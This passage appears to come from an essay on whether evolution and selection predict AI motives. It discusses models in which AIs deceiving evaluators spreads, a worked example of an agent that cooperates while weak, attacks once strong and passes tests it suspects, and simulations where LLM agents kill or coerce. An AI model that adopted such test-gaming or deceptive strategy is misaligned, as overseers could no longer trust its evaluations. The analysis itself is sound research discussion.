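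The other simulation produced something like childhood play. The learner had to open boxes to get food, but in one version the boxes were empty for the first half of its life. The best reward function rewarded opening them anyway, so the learner had already learned how by the time food appeared. Some other reward functions led it to open boxes even more often, but then it didn't stop to eat. A motive can therefore increase fitness at one strength and reduce it at another.

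These results depend on the learners' limitations. Singh and colleagues gave the bird a poor memory and then allowed a reward that compensated for it. They note that in a stable world, a good enough learner with enough time could do as well as possible when rewarded only for fitness. They also quote the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, who argued that an agent that fully understood the world would do best if it cared only about its number of descendants. The simulations help explain why animals with short lives and little knowledge have many motives, but they don't show that every possible mind would benefit from having many.

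### Contraception and fertility

Contraception provides the test needed to answer the Deep Blue objection. People who use a condom know that it prevents pregnancy. If they wanted sex only as a means of reproduction, they would lose interest in it, just as people stop wanting any subgoal that no longer serves its purpose. They don't lose interest, so the desire for sex is not merely a subgoal of having children. Some people may still have reproduction as a supergoal, since a couple might use contraception to have their children at a better time.

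Fertility figures are harder to interpret. In the discussion of Jacob Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), an essay about human success, a participant put the world average at 2.3 children per woman. That is slightly more than the 2.1 needed to keep a population stable, although many developed countries are below 2.1. Even people who cared only about reproduction would average about two surviving children if food or disease kept their population from growing, so an average near two doesn't show that people have other goals. People who could raise more children and choose not to are more informative. Another participant observed that those with the most freedom to choose tend to have fewer.

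People who have fewer children might be making a trade-off that leaves them with more grandchildren. Suppose one couple has two children who can each afford to raise three of their own, while another has five who can each afford only one. The first couple has six grandchildren and the second has five. Researchers could test this explanation by counting grandchildren and later descendants. It fails if larger families still have more of them.

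The writer Kaj Sotala suggests that low fertility may be a normal response to modern conditions. Foragers generally had smaller families than farmers, for whom children were an economic asset, and people limited family size by infanticide or neglect long before they had reliable contraception. Sotala cites the economist Robin Hanson's idea that wealth is returning people to living like foragers. He also mentions a 2022 survey in which 22 per cent of people neither had nor wanted children. The other 78 per cent had or wanted them, so most people do seem to want children, along with other things. The comparison with infanticide is weaker, because it follows a dangerous and exhausting pregnancy, which contraception avoids.

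Sperm donation is a better test because it largely removes the trade-off, since other people raise the children. If a man with two children at home fathered 20 more by donation, he would have 11 times as many children with little effort. Yet in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, a dialogue from October 2023, a critic of Cannell who posts as TekhneMakre points out that men are rarely very interested in donating. Cannell answers that some make great efforts to donate for little or no pay, and that a few have committed serious crimes to father more children. These men may come close to having genetic success as a supergoal, but they are exceptions.

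Sotala explains the general lack of interest by the absence of sperm banks in the environment where humans evolved. This is a good explanation, but it also counts against the motive reading. A man who wanted as many genetic descendants as possible would become interested in sperm banks once he learned that they exist, even though his ancestors never encountered them.

Selection may eventually change this. If people differ genetically in how much they want children, and those who want them more have larger families, the desire for children should become stronger over many generations, but effective contraception has been widely available for only a few. Cannell says devices like condoms are at least 5,000 years old, which would be about 200 generations, but selection could have produced an aversion to them only if enough people used them and had fewer descendants as a result.

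### Are humans a failure of selection?

The sperm bank argument comes from a dispute over whether humans show that selecting for one thing can produce a mind that wants another. The dispute matters to people who use human evolution to forecast how AI will behave. Nate Soares, an AI researcher, argued that humans do show this. Cannell replied that humans are one of selection's greatest successes. By Cannell's estimate, humans score more than 10,000 times as high as a typical great ape species on a measure such as the number of copies of their genes. If intelligent minds tended to turn against reproduction, Cannell argues, the archaeological record should contain other intelligent species that died out because they stopped having offspring.

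That record is weak evidence, since no other species is known to have reached a human level of technology. Extinction is also an extreme test, because people could care about many things besides reproduction and still have enough children to keep the species going.

The two sides often argue past each other because they are answering different questions.

| Question | Kind of question | What would answer it |
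|---|---|---|
| Are humans far more numerous than other apes? | Fact | A count, which nobody disputes |
| Do people try to spread their genes? | Fact | What they do when they could spread them cheaply |
| Will human motives keep producing many descendants? | Fact | Future births |
| Should one judge individuals or the species? | Measure | A choice of definition |
| Does success mean more copies or a larger share? | Measure | A choice, informed by what selection increases |

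#### What people want

Cannell argues that many people have explicitly pursued reproductive success without knowing the modern concept, such as an ancient Sumerian who lived for the success of his children and kin, or nobles who cared about bloodlines. Cannell also thinks that a brain running on about 20 watts could not calculate inclusive fitness directly, so indirect motives are the best design available. The simulations support this second argument, but it explains why people have other motives and does not show that they want genetic success.

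In *humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares separates caring about children from caring about genes. Most parents would presumably still love their children if the children somehow replaced their DNA with silicon. Soares also imagines a person being offered the chance to be killed and have their atoms used to make a being that would spread their genes as effectively as possible. Anyone whose supergoal was genetic success should accept eagerly, but most people would be horrified.

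These thought experiments rely on what people think they would do, and people can be wrong about their own motives. Sperm donation is firmer evidence because it concerns what people actually do. Together, the two kinds of evidence make a strong case that most people don't have genetic success as their supergoal. Cannell accepts that some individuals strongly pursue inclusive fitness and others don't pursue it at all, but he considers this variation irrelevant to the success of the species. The two sides therefore disagree less about people's motives than their conclusions suggest.

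#### What counts as success

TekhneMakre objects that selection within a population favours variants that increase their share of the gene pool, which need not increase their number of copies. Suppose each individual reproduces alone, and a variant helps its carriers reproduce but also harms everyone. When a share p of the population carries it, a non-carrier has 1 − 0.2p offspring and a carrier has 5 per cent more. The variant spreads because carriers always have more offspring than non-carriers. Once everyone carries it, each individual has 1.05 × 0.8 = 0.84 offspring, and the population shrinks by 16 per cent every generation.

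Cannell replies that a measure can't capture what evolution favours if a species can succeed on it by dying out, and that selection also acts on groups and species. Selection among groups occurs, but most of the selection that shaped human bodies and brains probably took place within populations. TekhneMakre is right about what selection within populations increases. Cannell can still call a numerous species successful, but a large population doesn't show that each person's motives maximise the share of their own genes.

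Sotala rejects the idea that selection aims at fitness. In his example, a breeder who likes light-coloured moths starts with 120 copies of a variant for light colour and 80 of one for dark colour. The breeder lets more of the light moths reproduce, so the next generation has 5,400 copies of the light variant and 2,600 of the dark one. The light variant's fitness is 5,400/120 = 45, and the dark variant's is 2,600/80 = 32.5. But the breeder was selecting for colour, and the fitness figures only measure how strong that selection was. The colour that natural selection favours can also change. Dark peppered moths became common in England when soot blackened the cities, and light ones recovered when the air became cleaner.

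Sotala concludes that one should compare people with the traits that selection favoured in their ancestors. Those traits, which people still have, included caring for children, sexual jealousy and many others. On this account, people who put art before having children have not departed from what selection produced, because selection gave their ancestors several motives that could conflict.

This is a good reason not to call humans a failure, but it doesn't make fitness an empty label. Selection favoured dark moths in sooty cities and light moths in clean ones for the same reason: birds found fewer of them, so they left more offspring. The selection reading requires only that the same criterion apply in each case. Sotala's description of people as having many motives with different histories counts against the motive reading.

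During the dialogue, TekhneMakre also stopped describing evolution as having a goal that humans could betray. Evolution doesn't plan or care about the future, so people can't be "values-misaligned" with it, as they could be with an agent that created them. TekhneMakre proposed "selection-misaligned" for cases where a process selects for one thing but produces an agent that pursues another. Cannell still describes evolution as optimising for fitness, and says the result is the only measure that matters. The new term doesn't change the factual claim about people's motives.

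#### Whether the success will last

Cannell uses only the historical record and regards predictions that humans will stop spreading their genes as speculation. TekhneMakre replies that what people say they want is already evidence about what they would do with more power. *Evolution has succeeded at aligning homo sapiens brains to date*, from the same debate, asks how likely it is that evolved motives serve fitness only in conditions like those of the past. Billions of births show that these motives have served fitness in many new conditions so far, but can't show how people will behave once they have far more control over reproduction.

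Even future evidence might not settle the dispute. A participant in the discussion of Cannell's essay pointed out that history so far is equally consistent with selection for copies of DNA and with selection for copies of the information in it, in whatever form. If people one day copied their minds into computers and gave up their biological bodies, no human DNA molecules would remain. This change could count as a complete failure by the first measure and an enormous success by the second.

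## Arguments from evolved animals to designed minds

Until recently, every intelligent creature anyone had observed was a product of natural selection, so people predicting how artificial minds will behave have often started from animals and humans. Such an inference holds only if the machine shares whatever caused the animal's behaviour, which may be its ancestry, the competition it faced or its situation.

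Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives three grounds for predicting what a highly intelligent machine will pursue, and intelligence by itself is not one of them. Its designers may have succeeded in giving it a particular goal. It may have inherited its motives from a human template, as a detailed copy of a person's brain would. Or an aim such as gaining resources may be useful for so many goals that the machine would probably adopt it anyway.

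### Will a designed mind share human drives?

Intelligent animals protect themselves and often fight back when attacked, but this doesn't show that an intelligent machine would. Bostrom compares the mistake of assuming it would to old science-fiction magazine covers that showed insect-like monsters carrying off women. The artists apparently never considered why a giant insect would be attracted to a woman. An alien that had evolved would probably at least care about food, injury and its young, but a machine need not care about any of these for their own sake.

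Yudkowsky examined one drive, retaliation, in detail. In his example, someone punches an AI on the nose. In a person, adrenaline would flow and the hands would form fists before the person thought about it. A young AI without these reflexes might conclude only that it should stand somewhere else next time. If it understood people better, it would realise that the attacker would aim at it wherever it stood, and it might ask the attacker to stop wanting to hit it.

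Punching back is much harder to think of. The AI would have to understand that the attacker meant to harm it, that two people can be opponents like the players in a chess game, and that attackers hit less often if they expect to be hit. An AI might not even see itself as the target. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, someone who hates a traffic-control AI removes a gigabyte of its memory. The AI can tell that it will now model traffic less well, but it has no particular reason to see this as an attack on itself rather than on its memory or the city's traffic.

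People often answered Yudkowsky that retaliation is useful, so an AI would discover this and make it an instinct. Yudkowsky accepts that an AI might retaliate, but only as a subgoal. Human neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, so people need ready-made reactions. A computer performs billions of steps a second, so it can work out each time whether retaliating would help. A reflex might save it a millisecond, but would also make it retaliate when this damaged its real goals, for example in front of a crowd that would then demand its destruction.

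This reply assumes that the AI chooses its own motives. Training can also create habits that the system never chose. An AI rewarded for hitting back in thousands of simulated fights might keep hitting back where it no longer helped, much as people like sugar even when they already have enough to eat.

Yudkowsky makes the same argument about selfishness. Natural selection acted mainly on individuals, so human drives centre on a person's own food, children and reputation. A mind with a different origin could lack this focus on itself, leaving its designers no selfishness to suppress. It would still maintain its own parts when they were useful, just as people look after their computers without valuing them for their own sake.

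The strongest objection to Yudkowsky's blank slate is that engineers now build AI by first training language models to predict human writing. To continue a quarrel convincingly, a model has to learn when people retaliate. Yudkowsky did expect an AI to have read countless accounts of people punching back. In a 2001 footnote, he allowed that a fairly stupid AI might copy the response from literature, or might instead "burst into tears" and accuse the attacker of not loving it. Learning to imitate human writing, which he addressed only in that footnote, is now the normal starting point.

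A model trained on human writing could easily act out human drives that it has no biological reason to have. It might imitate jealousy without having a mate, for instance. Which drives it showed would depend on what people write about and on its later training. Human writing also contains forgiveness and condemnations of revenge, and predicting revenge is not the same as wanting it. The inference that designed minds will share human drives is still more plausible than it was in 2001, but that is because the machines learn from people, not because they are intelligent.

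### Orthogonality and instrumental goals

Berglas predicts more boldly that competition will leave only machines whose supergoal is to exist. This conflicts with at least the spirit of Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Exceptions to the thesis include a very simple system, which could not hold a very complex goal, and a mind with an urgent wish to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long.

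Bostrom's thesis is about which minds are possible, and he adds that it doesn't imply they would be easy to build. Berglas instead argues about which minds would become common. Even if competition eliminated every AI that wants to make paper clips, it wouldn't follow that such an AI is impossible.

Bostrom also explains why machines with very different final goals might behave alike. An agent is more likely to achieve a future goal if it survives and keeps the goal. It will also usually do better with more intelligence, better technology and more resources. Even an AI that wanted only 32 paper clips might use more resources to keep checking that it had made them, if it valued no other action more.

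Whether an agent pursues these instrumental goals depends on its circumstances. A sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself permanently and digests the part of its brain it no longer needs. An AI with reliable advisers might likewise have little use for more intelligence, and one that arrived after others had taken all the resources might be unable to expand.

An agent may even have reason to change its final goals. Suppose other agents can inspect its goals and will trade only with partners who value keeping promises for its own sake. The agent may then gain by coming to value promise-keeping that way. People sometimes do something similar when they decide to have a child whom they expect to love for its own sake. Dealing with others can therefore give an agent a new final goal, which need not be survival.

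Competing machines might all protect themselves even if none valued its existence for its own sake. One could test a machine's motive by offering to replace it with a more capable machine that has the same final goal. A machine that protected itself only to pursue that goal should accept, while one that valued its existence for its own sake should refuse. Bostrom suggests that software agents, which can copy themselves exactly, may care more about preserving their goals than about preserving any one copy.

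### Would competition remove other goals?

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* accepts that a highly intelligent paper-clip maker is possible, but argues that it would probably lose to rivals that valued intelligence for its own sake. Unlike these rivals, it would have to keep working out what counted as a paper clip as its understanding of physics changed, and it would have to reject changes to its motives that would make it more competitive.

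How much a goal slows an AI's growth depends on when the AI acts on it. Suppose two AIs start with equal resources. One doubles its resources every year, while the other uses some of its resources to make paperclips and grows by a factor of only 1.8. After 20 years, the paperclip-maker will be 12 per cent of its rival's size (0.9^20). But an AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible in the long run would make none until it had won, so until then it would grow as fast as its rival. Competition would therefore eliminate AIs that made paperclips early and leave those that waited.

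The post addresses this reply, arguing that such a goal would probably not survive as the AI came to understand itself. It cites human drives that have changed in this way, such as the urge to explore the next valley, which has led people to map the cosmic microwave background. But people have never been able to inspect and protect their own goals, as an advanced AI might, and even without that ability they have kept their taste for sugar, as the post acknowledges. A commenter questions whether competition favours intelligence, since ants are very successful and huge numbers of simple, fast-copying programs might outcompete a few clever ones.

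The post concedes that an AI could also win so quickly that competition ended before it affected the AI's goals. It replies that keeping control would still require great intelligence, but the AI could value that intelligence only as a means. The post's argument is easier to test than Berglas's because it names evidence that would count against it, such as increasingly capable models keeping their exact training targets as their picture of the world changed.

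### Selection under human control

In 2023 the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection will act on AI systems and make them selfish. Selection requires only that individuals vary, that their differences be heritable, and that some leave more copies than others. AI systems meet all three conditions. An AI that breaks the law when it won't be caught gives its company more options than one that never does, so other companies may copy the lawbreaking AI.

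Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, reply that domestic animals satisfy the three conditions too. Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by killing aggressive ones or preventing them from breeding. The conditions therefore don't determine which traits will spread. That depends on who controls reproduction, and so far people have decided which AI systems to develop, copy and withdraw. AI development also differs from most natural selection because engineers plan their changes, redesign whole systems and borrow ideas from competitors.

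Berglas's own examples of the apple tree and the toaster fit this account, since an AI that lasted the way they do would have to be useful to people. Boudry and Friederich note that one could describe cocker spaniel genes as tricking breeders into copying them by making the dogs cute, but this adds nothing to the simpler explanation that people like cute dogs.

Domestication doesn't guarantee safety, since breeders have produced fighting dogs and armies may want AI systems that are good at killing. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be very dangerous if they "went feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing power.

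A clever AI might also notice what its breeders want and hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich reply that this objection assumes the selfishness it is meant to explain. Their reply succeeds against the claim that an AI would hide a selfish motive, but a tendency to mislead could also spread without one. If evaluators sometimes mistake confident wrong answers for good ones, they will favour systems that give such answers, whatever those systems want.

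### A model of AIs that design their successors

Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models programs that design their own successors. People decide how much computing power to give each program's line, and a program's fitness is the amount it receives. Unlike DNA, which changes through small random mutations, a program can produce a successor quite unlike itself. Harris therefore represents the possible designs as an endlessly branching tree in which no design recurs.

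Fitness need not rise in this model, because a program may design worse successors. Even when fitness rises at first, another line may eventually outnumber the fittest program's. Suppose program A receives enough computing power to triple its numbers, but its descendants only replace themselves. Program B and all its descendants multiply by 1.5. A's line leads by 3 to 1.5 after one generation, but B's leads by 3.375 to 3 after three. Harris shows that a line's long-run success depends on the geometric mean of its growth over many generations.

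Harris then also assumes that fitness has an upper limit and that every program has at least some fixed chance, η, of producing a "locked" copy that only ever copies itself. Under these assumptions, the population's average fitness approaches the highest level that any program in the tree can reach or get arbitrarily close to. For example, if that level is 10 and η is 0.2, at least a fifth of each unlocked program's successors are locked copies, so the programs that keep redesigning themselves can multiply by at most 8 per generation. Locked copies of the best programs multiply by nearly 10 and eventually take over.

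By then, almost every program does nothing but reproduce itself unchanged, which looks like what Berglas predicted. However, the locked copies took over because people rewarded their fitness and because Harris assumed that locking was always possible, and they don't have to represent existence as a goal.

In the model's main application to safety, a program's fitness is its real ability plus its success at deceiving human evaluators, and programs inherit the two traits independently. If ability can contribute at most 7 units of fitness and deception at most 3, the population approaches a fitness of 10, so both traits approach their maximum. Deception therefore spreads even if no program starts out selfish. The model assumes that deceiving people takes no effort away from real work. If it did, selection might favour less deception.

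Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tests instead of human judgement. Programs might still exploit flaws in the tests, but they would gain nothing specifically from deceiving people. The model leaves out communication between AIs and their responses to people's actions, so it can't show whether programs would also learn to influence the people who choose the tests.

### A model of AIs that depend on people

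*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) examines when selection would favour AIs that help people. In the model, AIs of the same lineage share software and infrastructure, so one failure can hit all of them at once. This happens with probability p in each generation. An AI can either help people, which reduces its normal growth by a fraction c, or use all its resources to copy itself. After a failure, people restore a helpful AI with probability s and a selfish one with probability 1 − s.

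Even when AIs depend on people, selection never favours helping if people restore helpful and selfish AIs equally often (s = ½), since selfish AIs get the same human support without giving up any growth. People can also reward AIs in normal times. If the reward is a fraction B of normal growth, selection favours helping all the time when rB is at least c, where r is 2s − 1 and c is the fraction of growth an AI gives up by helping. Lo and Zhao point out that this condition resembles Hamilton's rule, with people's accuracy in choosing whom to reward taking the place of relatedness. If helping reduces growth by 10 per cent and people are right nine times in ten, r is 0.8 and the reward must be at least 12.5 per cent of normal growth.

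Without such rewards, helping can still be worthwhile as insurance against failure. The table assumes that failures occur in 5 per cent of generations, helping carries a 10 per cent penalty, people restore only helpful AIs, and no AI can restore itself. A lineage of selfish AIs multiplies by 1.5 in a normal generation.

| Share of the lineage's acts that help | Growth in a normal generation | Growth in a failure | Long-run average |
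|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | × 1.50 | × 0 | × 0 |
| 0.25 | × 1.46 | × 0.25 | × 1.339 |
| 0.5 | × 1.43 | × 0.5 | × 1.352 |
| 1 | × 1.35 | × 1 | × 1.330 |

The entirely selfish lineage grows fastest until the first failure destroys it. The best share is 0.5, and over 100 generations a lineage with that share would typically grow to about five times the size of one that always helped. Lo and Zhao's general formula for the best share, when it falls between 0 and 1, is

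f\* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + h)/(2s − 1)

Here h is the AIs' ability to restore themselves, as a fraction of people's ability to restore them. If people make one mistake in ten (s = 0.9), the best share in the example falls from 0.5 to 0.38. If the AIs can also restore themselves a third as well as people can (h = 1/3), the best share falls to zero.

Selection can undermine the conditions that made AIs helpful. As the AI population grows, each AI may receive too little help from humans. Once investing in their own repair is productive enough, AIs do better to switch to it entirely. People may stop checking which AIs are helpful if everyone benefits from the checking but only some do the work. Even if selection favours some helping, that help may be too little to stop the human population from shrinking.

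Punishing selfish AIs favours helpful ones only if the punishment is neither too weak nor too strong. In one example, evaluators misjudge one AI in ten and reduce the number of copies made of any AI they judge selfish. Helping reduces an AI's growth by 10 per cent, only looking helpful by 15 per cent and escaping control by 20 per cent. Helpful AIs grow fastest only if the cut in copies is between about 12 and 56 per cent. Selfish AIs do better if the cut is smaller, and AIs that only look helpful do better if it is larger, because they avoid the penalties that helpful AIs sometimes receive by mistake.

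Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts, since nobody can yet estimate most of the quantities involved. Their model covers only behavior, because each AI inherits only a probability of helping. Like Harris's, it supports a machine version of the selection reading but not of the motive reading.

Still, selection might give such a motive to a machine more easily than to an animal. Genes could not easily encode the idea of inclusive fitness in a newborn's brain, whereas a language model can already describe its own continued existence. Competition among such systems could favour any that happened to adopt existence as a final goal, but it would equally favour those that pursued it as a means to another goal.

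### Does training resemble evolution?

Selection favoured genetic success, but most people want other things, and this mismatch is the basis for another argument about the effects of training. Engineers similarly train an AI by favouring whatever scores well. Nate Soares argued in 2022 that an AI might therefore acquire goals its makers never chose, and that the difference between its goals and the intended ones would show once the AI was capable enough to act in new ways. Soares and Yudkowsky argued similarly in their 2025 book on the danger of superhuman AI.

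Like evolution, the training procedure has no goals of its own, so evolution's lack of goals is little reason to reject the comparison. The procedure repeatedly adjusts the strengths of a network's connections to improve a score. The question is whether the resulting mind will aim at what the score was meant to measure.

A better objection is that selection and training shape different things. Training adjusts a network's connections directly, whereas selection changes the genome, which guides the brain's growth but is far too small to specify each of its roughly hundred trillion connections. Selection's failure to produce people who care only about genetic success is therefore more like failing to give an AI a goal by choosing only the size and layout of its network, which no engineer tries to do. Training may be able to give a network an abstract goal even though no genome could reliably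 build one into a brain.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes prefers to compare AI training with learning within a person's lifetime. The brain's reward circuits correspond to the training signal, and the person's values correspond to the trained AI's goals. Lifetime learning is closer to how engineers train AI, because in both, experience adjusts the connections of a single network through prediction and reward.

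Learning within a lifetime also produces goals that differ from the reward signal. A woman may refuse a drug that would stimulate her reward circuits all day because she wants to see her children grow up. But human learning gives less reason than evolution does to expect that training will fail completely. Reward and upbringing lead most children to care about their families and friends, though nobody can predict exactly what a given child will come to love. This comparison is also limited, because a child begins with hunger, fear and other evolved drives that a new network lacks.

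None of these objections refutes the weaker claim that a process selecting for one thing can produce a mind that wants another. This is possible because good scores in training don't determine which goal a mind has. Suppose that in 10,000 training conversations, users always recognise a correct answer and reward it. An AI that aims to be correct and one that aims to please will both get full marks. They will first behave differently when a user is mistaken, which may not happen until after training.

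Human evolution shows that such a gap can occur, but the argument would hold even if people had never evolved. The argument doesn't establish how often training leaves a gap, how large the gap will be, or whether it will be dangerous. Researchers can now study those questions in trained systems, and even modest evidence from them is more informative than a comparison with apes.

### One goal, two kinds of conduct

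Suppose an agent cares only about gaining resources. Cooperating with its neighbour brings it 10 units. A successful attack brings 30, and a failed one costs 20. If the chance of success is q, the expected gain from attacking is

30q − 20(1 − q) = 50q − 20

This exceeds 10 when q is greater than 0.6. The agent cooperates reliably while weak and attacks once it is strong enough, although its goal never changes.

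| Chance of success | Expected gain from attack | Gain from cooperation | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −5 | 10 | Cooperates |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | Cooperates |
| 0.7 | 15 | 10 | Attacks |
| 0.9 | 25 | 10 | Attacks |

Bostrom describes a machine whose final goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible. People might arrange things so that it could calculate the most digits by helping them. But if it later expected to calculate more by destroying humanity, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn". The argument depends only on how well each option serves the agent's goal, so it needs no premise about evolution and would apply equally to a machine whose goal was to make paper clips.

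Now suppose a second agent cares about its neighbour and counts attacking that neighbour as a loss of 40, on top of any resources gained or lost. It never attacks, because even a certain victory would leave it worse off (30 − 40 = −10). When the chance of success is below 0.6, the two agents behave identically, so an observer could not tell them apart even after watching a thousand peaceful meetings.

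An observer could test an agent by staging an easy opportunity to attack, but the agent may suspect a test in which any attack would fail. If a real attack would succeed nine times in ten, and the agent puts the chance of a test at t, its chance of success is 0.9(1 − t). This is above 0.6, the level needed to make attacking worthwhile, only if t is less than one third. A self-interested agent that put t higher than that would pass every test.

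Incentives can make good conduct more reliable without changing the agent's goal. If the agent lost 100 from a failed attack instead of 20, it would attack only when its chance of success was above 85 per cent. If instead it gained 25 from cooperation rather than 10, the threshold would be 90 per cent. If it gained 30 or more from cooperation, it would never attack. These safeguards would last only as long as others could keep rewarding or punishing the agent.

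An observer who has seen a system only cooperate can't tell whether it does so from learned habit, from concern for others or from a calculation that could change. Real systems may often follow habits rather than calculate what each act will bring them. A system with a habit of cooperating might continue even when an attack would benefit it. Its past conduct would then be a better guide to what it will do, at least in situations like those it had already met.

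A mixture of kindness and violence also doesn't show that a single goal explains both. Young ant queens that dig a nest together and later fight to the death behave much like the agent in the first table, but they could be following one rule before their workers emerge and another afterwards. In mice, the neurons that promote care are largely separate from those that promote attack. A designed mind could have a single goal or separate rules. Finding out which would require changing what each act achieves and testing how the mind responds, or examining the mechanism directly.

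## What trained AI systems have been observed to do

When a language model helps in one setting and does harm in another, there are four main explanations. It may be imitating the human writing it learned from. Training may have rewarded the behaviour until it became a habit. The model may be using the behaviour to achieve some other goal. Or people may have kept and copied earlier systems that behaved this way and dropped the rest. This last explanation accounts for why a disposition became common, so it can be true alongside any of the others.

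| Explanation | A change that should alter the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Imitation of human text | Describing the same situation in different words |
| Rewarded habit | Changing what training rewards |
| Instrumental goal | Making the act useless for the model's purpose |
| Selection among systems | Changing which systems people keep and build on |

Only an instrumental goal would make help and harm two means to one supergoal.

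### Sharing and killing in simulated worlds

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) let language models control agents on a 30-by-30 grid. An agent uses 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stand still. It gains 50 units from food and can use 150 to reproduce. In most versions, it can also give energy to a neighbour, or kill the neighbour and take its energy. Masumori and Ikegami set the agents no goal, but told them that an agent without energy dies.

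When food was plentiful, agents running GPT-4o-mini reproduced exponentially. In longer runs with at most 60 agents, those running GPT-4o shared a lot and sometimes attacked. This is roughly what we would expect if the agents' only goal were survival, since an agent loses little by sharing when food is easy to find.

Two harsher tests fit that explanation less well. In one, two neighbouring agents had 20 units each and there was no food. An agent that stood still would last about 20 steps, and killing the other could roughly double that. In the other, agents were told to fetch treasure from beyond a poison zone that would kill them "soon". The percentages that Masumori and Ikegami report imply six trials per model, so the table gives results out of six.

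| Model | Attacked neighbour | Attacked when told it was a game | Gave energy away | Obeyed the order to cross poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

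If a survival goal caused the attacks, models that killed to stay alive should also have avoided the poison. GPT-4o did both. But Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half its trials and always obeyed the order to cross the poison, even though crossing was fatal. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually refused to cross, but it gave its energy away in five of six trials.

Avoiding the poison is weak evidence of a survival instinct, because an agent that cared only about the treasure would also have had reason to turn back. Models that obeyed got only about half as far as they did on a safe route, presumably because the poison killed them.

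Telling GPT-4o that it was a player in a simulation game cut its attacks from five to one. Masumori and Ikegami take this as a sign that the original attacks reflected a real survival instinct, which no longer applied when death was only part of a game. Imitation explains the drop at least as well, because the extra sentence changed the kind of story the model was continuing but not the rules about energy and death. Masumori and Ikegami themselves trace the behaviour to training text, which is full of human reasoning about survival. With so few trials, a difference this large would arise by chance about 8 per cent of the time even if the extra sentence had no effect.

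A better experiment would keep the same wording but change what an attack achieves. If killing a neighbour brought no energy, an agent that attacked to survive should stop, while one acting out a familiar story about desperate people might carry on.

Later simulations also give little support to the idea that agents have a single drive to survive. In *TerraLingua* (2026), agents, which could also make lasting artefacts, shared energy or otherwise behaved altruistically in every condition. Even in the most aggressive condition, altruistic acts were more than twice as common as aggressive ones (normalised counts of 0.31 and 0.12). In the Creative condition, agents made an average of 4.22 artefacts each but hardly looked for food or reproduced, and the population collapsed early.

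*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) compared all-altruist, all-selfish and mixed populations of AI agents and found that the mix had no consistent effect on survival time across models. Smaller models often lasted longer when they started out selfish, because altruists sometimes harvested too little and starved. In *The Energy Society* (2026), where every word an agent generates uses up part of the budget that keeps it running, agents competing with one another sometimes gave self-serving advice.

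Conduct also differs between models. Whale Alert's *Study finds continuous AI agents in Emergence World developed coordinated arson* (2026) describes simulations by the company Emergence AI in which Gemini 3 Flash agents committed 683 simulated crimes in 15 days. GPT-5-mini agents committed almost none, but they failed at survival tasks and died in large numbers. Claude agents committed no crimes when they lived only with one another, but used coercion when they lived with other models. Every group needed to survive, so that need alone can't explain these differences.

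Imitation better explains much of this, but the agents don't necessarily decide as people do. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) compared language-model agents with people in repeated social dilemmas. The agents resembled people in how much the group cooperated, but not in how individuals behaved.

### Selection by alignment tests

Selection could spread harmful conduct even if no system had any goals. Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, showed how this could happen, using a simulation without language models. Each simulated "model" is a collection of beliefs, and each belief has one number for its score on an alignment test and another for the good or harm it does in the world. Models with higher test scores leave more copies in the next generation. A belief counts as deceptive if it scores well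 but does harm.

In the simplest version, scores and real value follow bell curves with a correlation of ρ. The expected share of deceptive beliefs at the start is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π

This is 25 per cent when the test is unrelated to real value (ρ = 0), and still 10 per cent when the correlation is 0.8. After selection, an average of 35 per cent of beliefs were deceptive when ρ was 0, and none were when ρ was 1.

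Eicher then drew the beliefs from three groups. Benign and deceptive beliefs both had an average score of 0.7, while neutral beliefs averaged 0.2, so selection tended to favour benign and deceptive beliefs over neutral ones. As in the selection reading, one criterion, here the test score, explains the spread of both helpful and harmful traits.

When the deceptive group supplied 10 per cent of the beliefs at the start, 32 per cent of the final beliefs were deceptive. The true rise was smaller, because the starting beliefs also included deceptive ones from the neutral group. That group's average value was only 0.1, so many of its beliefs must have done slight harm while scoring above zero, which made them deceptive by Eicher's definition.

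Improving the evaluators cut the share of deceptive beliefs by 4.4 percentage points compared with the standard simulation, but it also lowered test scores. Updating the test questions without improving the evaluators lowered the beliefs' real value. Doing both and adding random mutation cut the deceptive share by 8.7 points, raised real value and left test scores about the same.

Whether selection spreads a trait through real AI systems depends on how much each system inherits from earlier ones. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that the behaviour developers choose for present models will strongly influence later ones. To show that selection spread a harmful trait, researchers would need records of the candidate versions a company tested and rejected. If the rejected versions had the trait as often as the accepted ones, selection among them didn't spread it.

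### Narrow training with broad effects

Training experiments give stronger evidence about causes, because researchers can change one thing and see what else changes. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without warning the user. The trained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time to a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model almost never did.

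A second model was trained on insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security class, and it showed almost none of the first model's hostility. Both models had learned to write insecure code, so that habit alone doesn't explain the hostility. It depended on whether the code implied bad intentions.

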